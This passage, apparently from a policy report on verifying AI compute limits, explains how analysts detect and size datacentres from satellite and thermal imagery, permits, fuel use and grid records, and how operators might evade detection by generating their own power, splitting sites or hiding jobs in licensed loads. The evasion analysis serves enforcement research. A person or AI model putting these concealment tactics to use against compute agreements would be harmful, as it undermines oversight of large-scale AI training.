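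Software can look for clearings automatically. Janosov, in *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, uses a standard vegetation index:

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) ÷ (near-infrared + red)

Healthy leaves reflect near-infrared light and absorb red light, so the index drops when bulldozers clear vegetation. It also drops when leaves fall in autumn, so Janosov compares images from the same season. But a new housing estate lowers the index as much as a datacentre does, and a desert or an old industrial area may have little vegetation to clear.

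Projects seem to go ahead once their land is cleared. SynMax, which sells construction tracking, claims in its post *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) that only one of the projects on its list of cleared sites, which total 136 GW, had been cancelled. This is the company's own count, and some projects may be too recent to have failed. The list also includes power projects (the cancelled one was a solar farm), so cleared land alone doesn't indicate a datacentre.

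An operator who moves into an existing building skips this stage. xAI put Colossus in a disused appliance factory, so the main building already existed and the changes were to the equipment around it.

### Substations, generators and permits

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the institute finds and measures AI datacentres, distinguishes a modern AI datacentre from a warehouse or factory by its combination of cooling units outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby substation. The generators look like narrow boxes in a neat row, without the fans that cooling units have. A large building surrounded only by lorries and loading bays is probably a warehouse.

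These features look different in different countries. American substations are usually open grey slabs covered with metal frames and transformers, while in China and the United Arab Emirates they may be indoors. A substation beside a datacentre may also belong to someone else.

The table shows how sharp the images must be. The pixel sizes come from the Federation of American Scientists and Epoch AI, and the intervals are estimates based on how quickly each feature changes.

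| What the analyst looks for | Pixel size needed | When to take an image |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared land, foundations, roofs | 10 m | About once a month during construction |
| Substations, generators, large cooling units | 50 cm | When the roof is on, then after each extension |
| Separate fans on a cooling unit | 30 cm or less | When all the units are in place |

Before the roof goes on, the foundations may briefly show where the rows of racks will stand, which could help an analyst estimate the site's capacity. If the first sharp image is taken later, it will show only the roof.

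Sharp images are too expensive for searching a whole country. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, one set of images of the United Kingdom's 244,000 km² would cost about $3.7 million, and nearly all of that area would be fields, hills and houses. Analysts therefore use free images or written sources to choose a few places and buy sharp images only of those.

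Epoch AI found a group of Amazon datacentres this way. It read that Amazon had sites in Madison County, Mississippi, searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they matched an Amazon datacentre it knew in Indiana. In New Albany, Ohio, it found Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for a Meta datacentre, but they were in a business park where several companies were building datacentres.

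Permits can reveal a datacentre's address and sometimes its power. In the United States an operator normally needs an air-quality permit for diesel generators, which lists their number and the power of each. If the owner of a supposed warehouse applied for twenty 2 MW generators, the permit office would have good reason to ask what needed 40 MW of backup. The generators' total capacity often matches the datacentre's peak power, but Epoch AI warns that it can be much lower, increasingly so at the largest AI sites. A training run can restart from saved progress after a power cut, so an operator who wanted to avoid attention could do without most of the generators and wouldn't need a permit for them.

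Published records of this kind are also patchy. Only some local governments put their permits online, and plans can change after a permit is issued. Someone avoiding a datacentre licence is also unlikely to describe the building as a datacentre in the permit application.

### Where images contradicted company statements

The Federation of American Scientists' study compares images with public statements at two sites. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's datacentre project, so it isn't an independent test of Epoch AI's methods, but the comparisons don't depend on those methods.

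In October 2024 Khazna, a datacentre builder in the Gulf, announced a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. It said it had broken ground by 15 October. A Sentinel-2 image taken the day before supports this, because it shows the outline of the site and a dark line that later turned out to be a road.

On 21 April 2025 Khazna said that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April shows that the builders hadn't finished the foundations, and on 22 August the eastern end of the building still had bare foundations. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase, but in its ordinary sense the announcement was at least four months early. Khazna had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but in April it postponed the first phase's completion to December 2026.

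According to the study, xAI had a permit for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 by April 2025. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

The study also estimated the site's grid supply. The local utility had published the ratings of two Colossus substations, 8 MW and 150 MW. A third looked about the same size as the larger one, so the study inferred another 150 MW, which matched the utility's later statements. The estimate was accurate only because the utility had already published the rating of a similar substation a few hundred metres away.

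In both cases the analyst knew the address from the start. The May 2024 image of the Ajman site shows some storage units and two fenced construction yards, but nothing that suggests a datacentre. The study concludes that satellite images work much better for following a known site than for finding an unknown one.

### Estimating power from fans

Once the cooling equipment is in place, an analyst can estimate from it how much power the site could draw, because the operator won't want to buy much more cooling than the computers need.

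Two types of equipment are common. A cooling tower blows air through falling water, some of which evaporates and carries heat away. From above it has a few fans several metres wide. An air-cooled chiller works like a large refrigerator and blows air over hot coils, usually with many small fans. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of products and fitted a separate model to each type. The models predict a unit's cooling capacity from the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit takes up. Epoch AI then calculates:

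IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power here means the power of the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lights. Peak PUE is the PUE at full power. Epoch AI normally assumes it is 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

If an analyst counts 12 chillers and the model gives 1.25 MW for each, the total is 15 MW. With an assumed cooling overhead of 1.1, the computing equipment could draw 13.6 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the whole site could draw 19 MW. If the site uses H100s, it could run about 10,700 of them.

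Epoch AI warns that a unit's true capacity could be between half and double the model's estimate, depending on operating conditions. The site in the example could therefore hold from 5,300 to 21,400 H100s. *A Narrow Path* would prohibit sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, so the fan count couldn't show whether this one was legal. Newer chips would raise the site's total in H100-equivalents.

In practice the errors have been smaller. Epoch AI found the true cooling capacity of two sites, and its estimates were almost exactly right. For other sites it used a different reference, such as a known number of chips, and the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the expected value. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4. But it adjusted the model after comparing it with these references, so these comparisons aren't an independent test.

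One of the two accurate results comes from a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a flow of 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

The permit confirms how much heat the towers can remove but doesn't show how much the computers produce. If some of the towers are spares, a power estimate based on all seven would be too high.

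The biggest errors come from misidentifying the equipment. When Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Standard Amazon datacentres pose a different problem because they have no obvious fans outside, yet a single one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks use more power.

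Researchers have disagreed about how useful such estimates are. According to a Federation of American Scientists study, Heim and Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. The study argues that images are good enough for broad estimates and gives Colossus as an example, where Epoch AI's calculations ranged from about 200 to 500 MW and the published figure was 300 MW. That is enough to tell a huge datacentre from a small one, but an inspector who had to prove that a site exceeded a legal limit would need better evidence.

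Other evidence can narrow the range. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates based on company statements, chip counts and cooling equipment. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW. An unlicensed operator wouldn't publish statements or chip counts, so an analyst studying a hidden site might have only the cooling fans to work from.

The fans also show a site's power capacity rather than its actual use. Epoch AI says the datacentres it covers typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average.

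### How much of the world's AI computing has Epoch AI located?

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes 15% for November 2025, so the share roughly tripled in about a year.

The hub lists 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of computing equipment and 19.6 GW of facility power. The sites average about 200 MW of facility power each, far above the thresholds in the proposed agreements. Epoch AI says datacentres below 100 MW could add up to a significant share of the rest.

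The missing 54% isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI mostly looks for the largest sites, leaves out most of those that opened before 2024, and has its best coverage in the United States. It learns about many sites from company announcements and the news. Its results show that a small research group can find large datacentres whose owners aren't hiding them, but not how often it would find datacentres whose owners are.

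### Cooling equipment at 10 MW, 1 MW and 100 kW

Koopmanschap and Barten look at how cooling equipment changes as a site gets smaller. They use government survey data to compare it with the cooling equipment already in American commercial buildings.

| Site | Typical cooling equipment | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Towers on 43% of buildings above 18,500 m² and 3% of the rest |
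| 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers in 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space |
| 100 kW | A 12-metre container with two to six small cooling units | Packaged air conditioning in 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor space |

At 10 MW, the clue is cooling equipment that looks too large for its building. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, and most buildings that need that much cooling are very large. A row of tall towers beside a 2,000 m² building would therefore look odd. But 3% of the nearly six million US commercial buildings is still close to 180,000. Most of those probably have a small rooftop unit rather than a row of towers on the ground, so an analyst would need images sharp enough to tell the two apart.

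A 10 MW site doesn't have to use cooling towers. Each building at Abilene draws well over 100 MW and uses air-cooled chillers. Koopmanschap and Barten describe chillers of a few hundred tons (one ton of cooling is about 3.5 kW). A 300-ton chiller removes about 1 MW of heat, so a 10 MW site would need ten or more, which is still an unusual number for a building of 2,000 m².

The amount of cooling per square metre is therefore a better clue than the type of equipment. Ten megawatts in 2,000 m² is 5,000 watts per square metre, while an office needs very roughly 100. An operator could disguise this by renting a much bigger building, since the same 10 MW spread over 100,000 m² would be 100 watts per square metre.

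At 1 MW the site needs one or two chillers, which hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices also have. At 100 kW the outdoor units are the same size as those of ordinary air conditioners. A drone can take sharper pictures from better angles, but the pictures would show the same equipment, and a government that is hiding a site can close its airspace.

Some evidence for the 10 MW limit comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program for finding datacentres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). One of the smallest was a university cluster.

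Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many larger sites the sample contained, which makes the perfect score hard to interpret. At the 95% confidence level, the true detection rate could be as low as 74% if there were ten sites, but would be at least 97% if there were 100. The four misses are weak evidence too, because a program that found half of all small sites would miss four in a row about once in 16 tries. They acknowledge that their limit depends on this single analysis and that others might find smaller sites with more effort.

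They also don't give a false-alarm rate. If the program wrongly flagged 1% of American commercial buildings, it would produce nearly 60,000 false alarms.

### What an infrared satellite measures

Visible images can show that a site has cooling equipment but not whether it is running. For that, an analyst can try a thermal camera. Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and the amount rises steeply with temperature:

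M = ε × σ × T⁴

Here M is the power radiated per square metre, T is the temperature in kelvin and σ is a physical constant. The emissivity, ε, is the material's radiation as a fraction of what a perfect emitter would give off at the same temperature. Near 27 °C, one extra degree raises the radiated power by about 1.3%.

eoPortal's *Thermal Imaging* describes two kinds of detector. The one on the American satellite Landsat 8 traps electrons until infrared light frees them, which produces a current. The other kind warms up slightly and changes its electrical resistance.

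The camera measures radiation, which an analyst converts into temperature by assuming an emissivity for the surface. If a roof has an emissivity of 0.90 and the analyst assumes 0.95, the roof will seem about 4 °C colder than it is. Shiny metal has a much lower emissivity, so a metal roof can look cold when it is hot. *HeatMat* (2026), a study that simulates city temperatures, attributes part of the gap between its results and a Landsat image to missing corrections for emissivity and the atmosphere.

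Also, the satellite measures the temperature of the surface, not the air. Masley, who has written a critique of research on datacentre heat, quotes NASA's explanation that the "surface" is whatever the satellite sees, which may be grass, leaves or a roof. A datacentre gets rid of most of its heat by warming air, so an insulated roof above the servers may be no warmer than the one next door, while the coils and metal casings of the chillers are hot.

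### Why pixel size matters

A thermal camera averages the heat from a chiller with the heat from everything else in the same pixel, and the same is true of the warm roof of an enrichment plant. NASA's *Surface Thermal Properties Data Access and Tools* lists thermal pixels 100 metres wide for Landsat and 70 metres wide for ECOSTRESS, an instrument on the International Space Station. SatVu, a British company, advertises thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 metres.

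The next table shows how much each of two warm objects would raise a pixel's reading: a 2,000 m² roof that is 5 °C warmer than the ground, and a 12 m by 2.5 m chiller that is 10 °C warmer. Both temperature differences are assumptions.

| Camera | Area of one pixel | Rise from the roof | Rise from the chiller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat | 10,000 m² | 1 °C | 0.03 °C |
| ECOSTRESS | 4,900 m² | 2 °C | 0.06 °C |
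| SatVu | 12 m² | 5 °C | Up to 7 °C |

Landsat might detect the roof if it were that warm, but it could not detect a single chiller. A row of ten chillers would raise the reading by 0.3 °C, which is less than the usual difference between a car park and a lawn. SatVu's camera could show each chiller separately.

SatVu hasn't shown how well thermal imaging works at ordinary sites. In December 2025 it released a thermal image of a cryptocurrency mine in Rockdale, Texas, one of the largest computing sites in the country (SatVu, 2025). In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), SatVu claims that such images reveal which parts of the substation and cooling plant are in use, and that they can show a site starting up days or weeks before the owner announces it. These claims are aimed at investors, and a mine that may need up to 500 MW is much easier to detect than a site of 1 or 10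 MW.

Clouds block thermal radiation, so thermal cameras in orbit can't provide the continuous monitoring "regardless of weather" that SatVu also advertises. SatVu couldn't have watched any site continuously when it wrote this in January 2026. Its second thermal satellite, HotSat-2, didn't launch until 30 March, according to the Federation of American Scientists. SatVu claims that a future group of satellites could return to a site up to 20 times a day, DataCentreNews UK reports.

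Each SatVu image covers 16 km², so imaging the whole United Kingdom would take more than 15,000 of them. Like sharp visible images, they are more useful for checking a suspected site than for searching for unknown ones.

### Sun, roofs, weather and water

The sun can warm a surface more than a datacentre does. On a clear summer day it delivers up to about 1,000 watts per square metre, and a dark roof absorbs most of that. Friedland says Landsat 8 passes over at 10:12 in the morning, when the sun has already been heating roofs for hours. An image taken before dawn avoids most of this heating, although concrete and tarmac stay warm for much of the night.

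Researchers can easily confuse the two sources of heat, as a recent dispute shows. In *The data heat island effect*, Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues (2026) used satellite data from 2004 to 2024 for 8,472 datacentres outside cities. They estimated that the surrounding land warmed by 2 °C on average after the datacentres opened, and by 9 °C in some places. The paper had not been peer reviewed by July 2026.

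Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, argues that concrete roofs and car parks could explain all of that warming. He points out that most of the sites were around 10 to 20 MW and that the data had pixels 500 metres wide. A 20 MW site would add just 80 watts per square metre across one pixel, a small fraction of the midday sun. Masley makes a similar argument about the buildings. Judge isn't neutral, because he works for the Uptime Institute, which certifies datacentres for their owners, but the arithmetic supports his argument. Marinoni and colleagues' figures therefore can't show that a satellite will detect a datacentre's waste heat.

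The Uruguayan outlet Amenaza Roboto, in an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center, examined 25 years of Landsat data for one datacentre, which belongs to the state telephone company Antel and has a maximum capacity of 12 MW. It found that the site stayed warmer than its surroundings and attributed this to the servers. If that is right, Landsat can detect server heat at a known site of about 10 MW, given enough images. But any large building would also be warmer than the land it replaced. To separate the two effects, an analyst could check whether the temperature rose when the servers started or when the builders finished the roof, or compare the site with a warehouse of the same age and material.

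The clearest independent measurements of waste heat were taken at ground level. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) describes how researchers drove cars with fast-response thermometers around four datacentres of 36 to 169 MW near Phoenix between June and October 2025. The air downwind averaged 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer than the air upwind, and was up to 2.2 °C warmer. The researchers could detect the difference up to about 500 metres away.

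Comparing upwind with downwind air removes most of the weather's effect, though a large car park would also warm the air passing over it. The results don't extend to small sites. A 1 MW datacentre gives off less than 3% as much heat as the smallest site in the study, and the average difference there was already under a degree. The method also requires someone to drive past the building, so a foreign government could rarely use it.

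Wind also makes the heat harder for a satellite to detect, because it cools the equipment and carries the warm air away. The Phoenix researchers found that air leaves the cooling units 8 to 14 °C warmer than the surrounding air, but it mixes quickly with cooler air.

Cooling with water hides more of the heat. A cooling tower removes much of it by evaporation, so the tower's surfaces stay cooler than the coils of an air-cooled chiller. Evaporating a litre of water takes about 0.68 kWh, so a site that removed 10 MW of heat entirely by evaporation would use about 350,000 litres a day, roughly as much as a thousand British households. The water company would have a record of that, unless the site had its own well or river supply. An operator could also sell the heat to a district heating network, but whoever runs the network would then know about the site.

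### The cold datacentre at Vineland

Thermal images are more useful for checking whether a known site is running. Nebius, a company that rents out AI computing, planned six 50 MW units at Vineland, New Jersey. According to SynMax, industry reports listed the first two as operational, with start dates in October 2025 and February 2026. SynMax flew a drone with a thermal camera over them on 9 March 2026.

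The first building looked finished, with cooling units all over its roof, but every unit was cold. The second was still a steel frame. SynMax concluded that neither was operating.

An ordinary photograph would have been enough for the second building, but the first needed a thermal camera. An analyst who counted the first building's fans would have estimated a capacity of tens of megawatts and might have assumed that the site was using it. At full load, its cooling units would have had to remove about 50 MW of heat, which a drone with a thermal camera would almost certainly have detected from close range.

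SynMax sells drone flights like this one and benefits when they contradict press reports, but it published the images. A single flight shows only one moment, so the servers could have been off for maintenance that day, or a few could have been running but giving off too little heat to detect. A site with no visible heat may also need a licence, because Singapore's law bases the requirement on design capacity.

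A warm cooling unit doesn't prove that a building contains computers, because the condensers on a cold store are warm too. Sites that resemble datacentres in their electricity use also resemble them in their heat, so a utility that can read a site's meter learns little from a thermal image. The image is more useful to a foreign government that can't see the meter, or when a site generates its own power and has no utility meter.

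## What if the power does not come from the grid, or the site is split?

A utility can't meter electricity it doesn't supply. Four large datacentre sites in the United States already run wholly or partly on their own gas turbines, mostly because their operators didn't want to wait for a grid connection. On-site generation leaves other evidence, such as fuel deliveries and hot exhaust. An operator who splits the computers among many small sites, or puts them inside a licensed datacentre or a large factory, leaves much less evidence.

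### How many datacentres generate their own power?

Engineers call this generation "behind the meter", because the electricity reaches the computers without passing through the utility's meter. If the site also has a grid connection, the meter records only the difference:

metered power = facility power − on-site generation

In *Bypassing the Grid*, a study by the research firm Cleanview, Thomas counts 59 American datacentres whose developers plan to generate their own power, about 90 GW in total. That is over a quarter of all planned US datacentre capacity, and developers announced 92% of the 90 GW after the start of 2025. Only about 2 GW was operating in mid-2026, with 1,498 MW at xAI's two Colossus sites near Memphis, 360 MW at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene and 132 MW at a Vantage site in Virginia.

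Other counts of the plans are about twice as high. According to Down To Earth's *US gas power proposals linked to data centres nearly doubled* (2026), the research group Global Energy Monitor found 189 GW of planned American gas projects for datacentres in August 2026, up from 97 GW at the end of 2025. EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) gives BloombergNEF's US figure as 165 GW in November and stresses that it isn't a forecast. Thomas found that 60% of the capacity on his own list was only announced or in early planning. But the operating total should rise soon. In September, SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI was about to open an off-grid campus in Texas with 1.4 GW of computing equipment and more than 500 gas engines.

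Lawful operators generate their own power mainly to save time. Thomas writes that connecting a datacentre to the grid in the busiest part of Virginia can take seven years. Microsoft has agreed to pay Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW of computing in New Jersey, or $11.6 million per megawatt each year. One developer ordered 29 turbines totalling 1.21 GW for $1.25 billion, about $1 million per megawatt. At Nebius's price, about a month of computing revenue would cover the purchase price of the turbines powering it, though not fuel or installation.

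Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that the local utility couldn't connect the Vantage site for many years, so Vantage brought in eight gas turbines. They have supplied all of the site's power since September 2025. The utility's records would therefore show no consumption at a lawful datacentre of over 100 MW.

An investigator therefore can't treat the lack of a grid connection as a sign that a datacentre is unlicensed, at least at a very large site. The 59 projects average 1.5 GW, so they don't show how common on-site generation is at 1 or 10 MW. Neighbours might still find it odd if a warehouse ran a 1 MW engine day and night.

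### The turbines at Colossus

xAI didn't hide its datacentre. The Memphis chamber of commerce announced it at a press conference in June 2024, and xAI began installing gas turbines soon afterwards. The dispute was about how many turbines were running and whether they needed air-pollution permits. The fullest dated account is the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline by a legal group that later sued xAI on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. The group asked the county health department for the site's permits on 1 August 2024, and the department found none.

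The published numbers differ because they count different things on different dates.

| Date | Turbines | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | 35 | Turbines on site, in photographs from an aeroplane |
| 24 April 2025 | More than 30 | Turbines running, in thermal images |
| 1 July 2025 | 24 | Turbines on site, in thermal images |
| 2 July 2025 | 15 | Turbines that the new permit allowed |

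After the first photographs, the mayor of Memphis said that only 15 of the 35 turbines were running. Ordinary photographs couldn't show whether this was true, because a turbine looks much the same whether or not it is burning gas. The legal group flew over again with a thermal camera and found that more than 30 were hot.

All 35 turbines were without a permit in April 2025. xAI had applied in January for a permit covering 15 of them, but the county didn't grant it until July. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure* subtracts those 15 and gives the number of unpermitted turbines as 20. Data Center Dynamics and the Federation of American Scientists also treat the 15 as already permitted in April.

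The figure of 24 comes from Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* and probably reflects a removal that was still under way. The Greater Memphis Chamber had announced in *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* that the site now received 150 MW from the grid and that about half of the operating turbines would stay until a second substation was ready. The Southern Environmental Law Center says xAI removed all the unpermitted turbines after receiving notice of a lawsuit on 17 June, but the July images show that it hadn't finished two weeks later.

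The county held that the temporary turbines could run without permits. The Tri-State Defender reports that more than 30 of them had run under a 364-day rule, and the NAACP says that the health department cited an exemption for "nonroad engines", a category that usually covers machines such as construction equipment. xAI told Fortune (2025) that its temporary units were "operating in compliance with all applicable laws". In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stated that even portable turbines need permits, which supports xAI's opponents. A county board had already dismissed their appeal as moot in December.

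By then xAI had installed more turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its second datacentre just across the state line. Noise complaints in November 2025 were the first public sign that they were running. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* describes a drone flight in late January 2026 whose thermal images showed 15 of the 27 turbines running without permits. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* puts the combined capacity of all 27 at nearly 500 MW. If the 15 were of average size, they could have supplied up to about 280 MW, so a thermal image can give a rough upper limit on a site's own generation.

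Mississippi's regulator considered the turbines exempt because they stood on trailers. In March 2026 it approved a permit for 41 turbines at the site. xAI has since agreed with the regulator to remove 69 mobile turbines over 11 months, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceXAI pats itself on the back for removing temporary turbines in Memphis*.

These cases show that thermal images can be used to determine how much equipment is running at a known address. They are weaker evidence that anyone would find a secret site, because xAI had announced the datacentre and residents could see the turbines. They also show that hundreds of megawatts of generation can run for months without a permit if the regulator believes none is needed.

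### What fuel and exhaust reveal

Koopmanschap and Barten call concealment "relatively straightforward at any scale" because an operator can generate power off the grid. That hides the electricity from the utility, but the operator still needs fuel. A small gas turbine or engine turns roughly 35% of its fuel's energy into electricity, so a 10 MW datacentre would need:

10 MW ÷ 0.35 ≈ 29 MW of gas

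Over a year that is about 250,000 MWh, the gas used by 22,000 typical British homes. A 1 MW site would use the same amount as 2,200 homes, and a 100 kW site the same as 220. If the gas comes through the public network, the gas company meters it, so the investigator could search its records instead of the electricity company's. As with electricity, high use alone would not identify a datacentre, because a bakery or a brickworks may use just as much. The records could still help, since most buildings burn more gas in winter and a datacentre would burn it at a steady rate all year.

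A diesel-powered site needs no pipeline, but a 1 MW site would burn about 6,900 litres a day, so a 30,000-litre tanker would have to come roughly every four days. A 10 MW site would need more than two tankers a day.

On-site generation also nearly triples the heat. A 10 MW datacentre on the grid gives off about 10 MW, while one that burns its own gas gives off the full 29 MW. Much of the extra heat leaves through a few exhaust stacks at several hundred degrees, so a thermal camera can detect it far more easily than the slightly warm air from a chiller.

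Air pollution is less useful for finding a site. The Southern Environmental Law Center cites a study of NASA data that found a 3% rise in nitrogen dioxide after Colossus opened. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a satellite analysis that found a 79% rise in peak pollution near the site. Both figures could be right, because pollution can rise much more in a short local peak than it does in general. But if turbines supplying 300 MW raised the general level by 3%, a 10 MW plant would raise it by about 0.1%, and changes in traffic or weather would hide that.

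Orders for large generating equipment are the easiest to trace. Three companies dominate the market for big gas turbines, and buyers wait years for delivery. To avoid the wait, developers now plan to use piston engines for nearly a quarter of the gas capacity they propose for American datacentres, according to Down To Earth. Meta's site in El Paso will use 813 generators of 450 kW each. A 1 MW datacentre would need only three generators of that size, and its order could be hard to tell from a hospital's order for emergency generators.

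Regulators and companies already record some of this evidence, as the table shows for the United States.

| Evidence | Who already records it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gas supply | The gas company, and the regulator that approves new pipelines | Doesn't show what the gas is for |
| Air permits | State or local environmental or health agencies | Exemptions for temporary equipment |
| Air pollution | Government monitoring stations and satellites | Too coarse for small sites |
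| Exhaust heat | Usually no regulator, unless it orders a flight | Someone must already suspect the site |
| Equipment orders | Manufacturers and buyers | Small generators have many other uses |

Air permits are the most informative of these records because they often list each turbine's model and capacity. AFP's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026) describes how Cleanview linked a planned 7.5 GW plant in Texas to Amazon by comparing the plant's air permits with Amazon's construction permits. Satellite images then showed builders clearing the land named in the air permits, and Amazon confirmed the connection. The comparison worked because both companies had applied for permits in their own names. Thomas notes that Ohio now approves on-site power plants within 45 days without a public notice or hearing, so outsiders there may learn about a plant much later than the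 state does.

### One site of 10 MW, ten of 1 MW or a hundred of 100 kW

An operator who stays on the grid can instead divide the computers among several buildings. Running about 6,000 H100s at full power, including cooling, takes 10 MW in total however they are divided.

The next table applies the earlier screening test, with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate, to three ways of dividing those chips. The consumer numbers are assumed for a large country. The last column estimates how many alarms an investigator would have to check, in random order, to find at least half of the computing.

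| Division | H100s at each site | Consumers screened | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real | Alarms to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site of 10 MW | 6,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 1 in 22 | 11 |
| Ten sites of 1 MW | 600 | 20,000 | 200 | 1 in 22 | 100 |
| A hundred sites of 100 kW | 60 | 300,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 33 | 1,600 |

Splitting the datacentre into smaller sites hardly changes the chance that any one alarm is real, because there are more unlicensed sites to find and also more lawful businesses with similar power use. But each site found accounts for less of the computing. If each alarm takes half a day to check, finding half the computing would take about a week when it is all at one site and 800 working days when it is split across a hundred sites.

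The calculation is too pessimistic if one discovery leads to others. A shared owner, equipment supplier or network provider may link ten sites, much as TNB's tenant database can link several cryptocurrency mines to one person. However, the smallest sites are harder to find than the calculation suggests, because lawful businesses that resemble a datacentre are probably more common at 100 kW than the 1% rate implies.

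Splitting a site can also take each part below a legal threshold. Singapore's licence starts at 3 MW of computing equipment, so it wouldn't apply to any of the ten 1 MW sites. *A Narrow Path* would require a licence at 100 H100-equivalents, so sixty H100s wouldn't need one. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore argue that an agreement must cover every combination of chips that together exceed its threshold. A national law could similarly count all the sites that one operator controls together.

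### Can distant sites train one model together?

Many small sites can easily serve users, because each can run its own copy of a model. Training is harder because the chips have to exchange results. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and each takes up two bytes. One full exchange then contains 200 gigabytes. If the sites exchanged results after every ten-second step, each would need to send:

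200 gigabytes × 8 ÷ 10 seconds = 160 gigabits a second

That requires very fast links. In some newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their copies. If they exchanged results only every hundred steps, the average data rate would fall to 1.6 gigabits a second, which an ordinary business fibre connection might carry. But the copies diverge between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same amount of computing.

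Google has trained models across several datacentres, so Thomas's claim that training currently requires all the computers to be in one place is too strong. Scher and Thiergart report that Google trained its first Gemini models this way, with the sites working in step over the company's own fast network. Google didn't publish the number of chips, but outside estimates of 12 to 19 groups of 4,096 chips would mean a total of 49,000 to 78,000. Meta trained its Llama 2 and 3 models in one or two datacentres each.

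Gemini's training shows that a very large run can span several sites, but not that it can use a hundred small ones with ordinary connections. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that training methods in which sites communicate less often had made substantial progress in small-scale academic work, and that they expected these methods to work at larger scale. They give no measured loss of efficiency for either kind of run. For illustration, they suppose that a run on 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites costs 30% more than a run in one place, and they argue that a government determined to break an agreement could afford that.

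If the loss were 30%, the operator would need 30% more chips or 30% more time, and total electricity use would rise accordingly. In Scher and Thiergart's example, each site would have 5,000 chips and draw about 8 MW with cooling. They consider that too small to help in a search for secret datacentres, but the site would still be a large customer for most utilities.

Koopmanschap and Barten note that the distinctive traffic of a training run normally stays inside the building, where outsiders can't see it. If the run is split between distant sites, some of that traffic has to travel between them. A telecoms company might notice several supposedly unrelated warehouses sending each other large amounts of data at regular intervals. But backups and video can also produce heavy traffic, and the pattern is harder to notice if the sites exchange data less often.

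### Computing inside a load that is already explained

Sometimes the utility knows about the load and can correctly explain most of it. A licensed datacentre might run a training job without the separate approval it needs, or a tenant might install AI servers in a building licensed only for ordinary cloud work.

Monitoring the grid connection can't distinguish an unlicensed job from permitted work at the same site. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that utilities and grid operators can track a datacentre's total load but not what is causing it. A 100 MW site could average between 60 and 80 MW, the usual range for large AI datacentres, and the 20 MW difference is enough to run and cool about 12,000 H100s. That is more than the 10,000 H100-equivalents that *A Narrow Path* would prohibit, yet the site's total load would still look normal. If the operator stopped some permitted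 work to make room for the unlicensed job, the total might not change.

Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that there were roughly 500 datacentres above 10 MW worldwide. Scher and Thiergart cite this estimate to show that many existing buildings have enough power for a cluster of 5,000 H100s. Some of these buildings belong to governments and house classified networks, and those governments might refuse to admit foreign inspectors. Military sites may also have their own power. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 nuclear reactors, each able to produce tens of megawatts of electricity or more. They think a state could secretly assemble hundreds of megawatts for a training run split across sites, though not easily.

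A large factory could hide a datacentre in a similar way, and the output check described earlier would miss one whose power use stays within the normal variation between plants. Separate meters on each building or production line would narrow the search, if the investigator has the right to install them and the operator can't run a cable around them.

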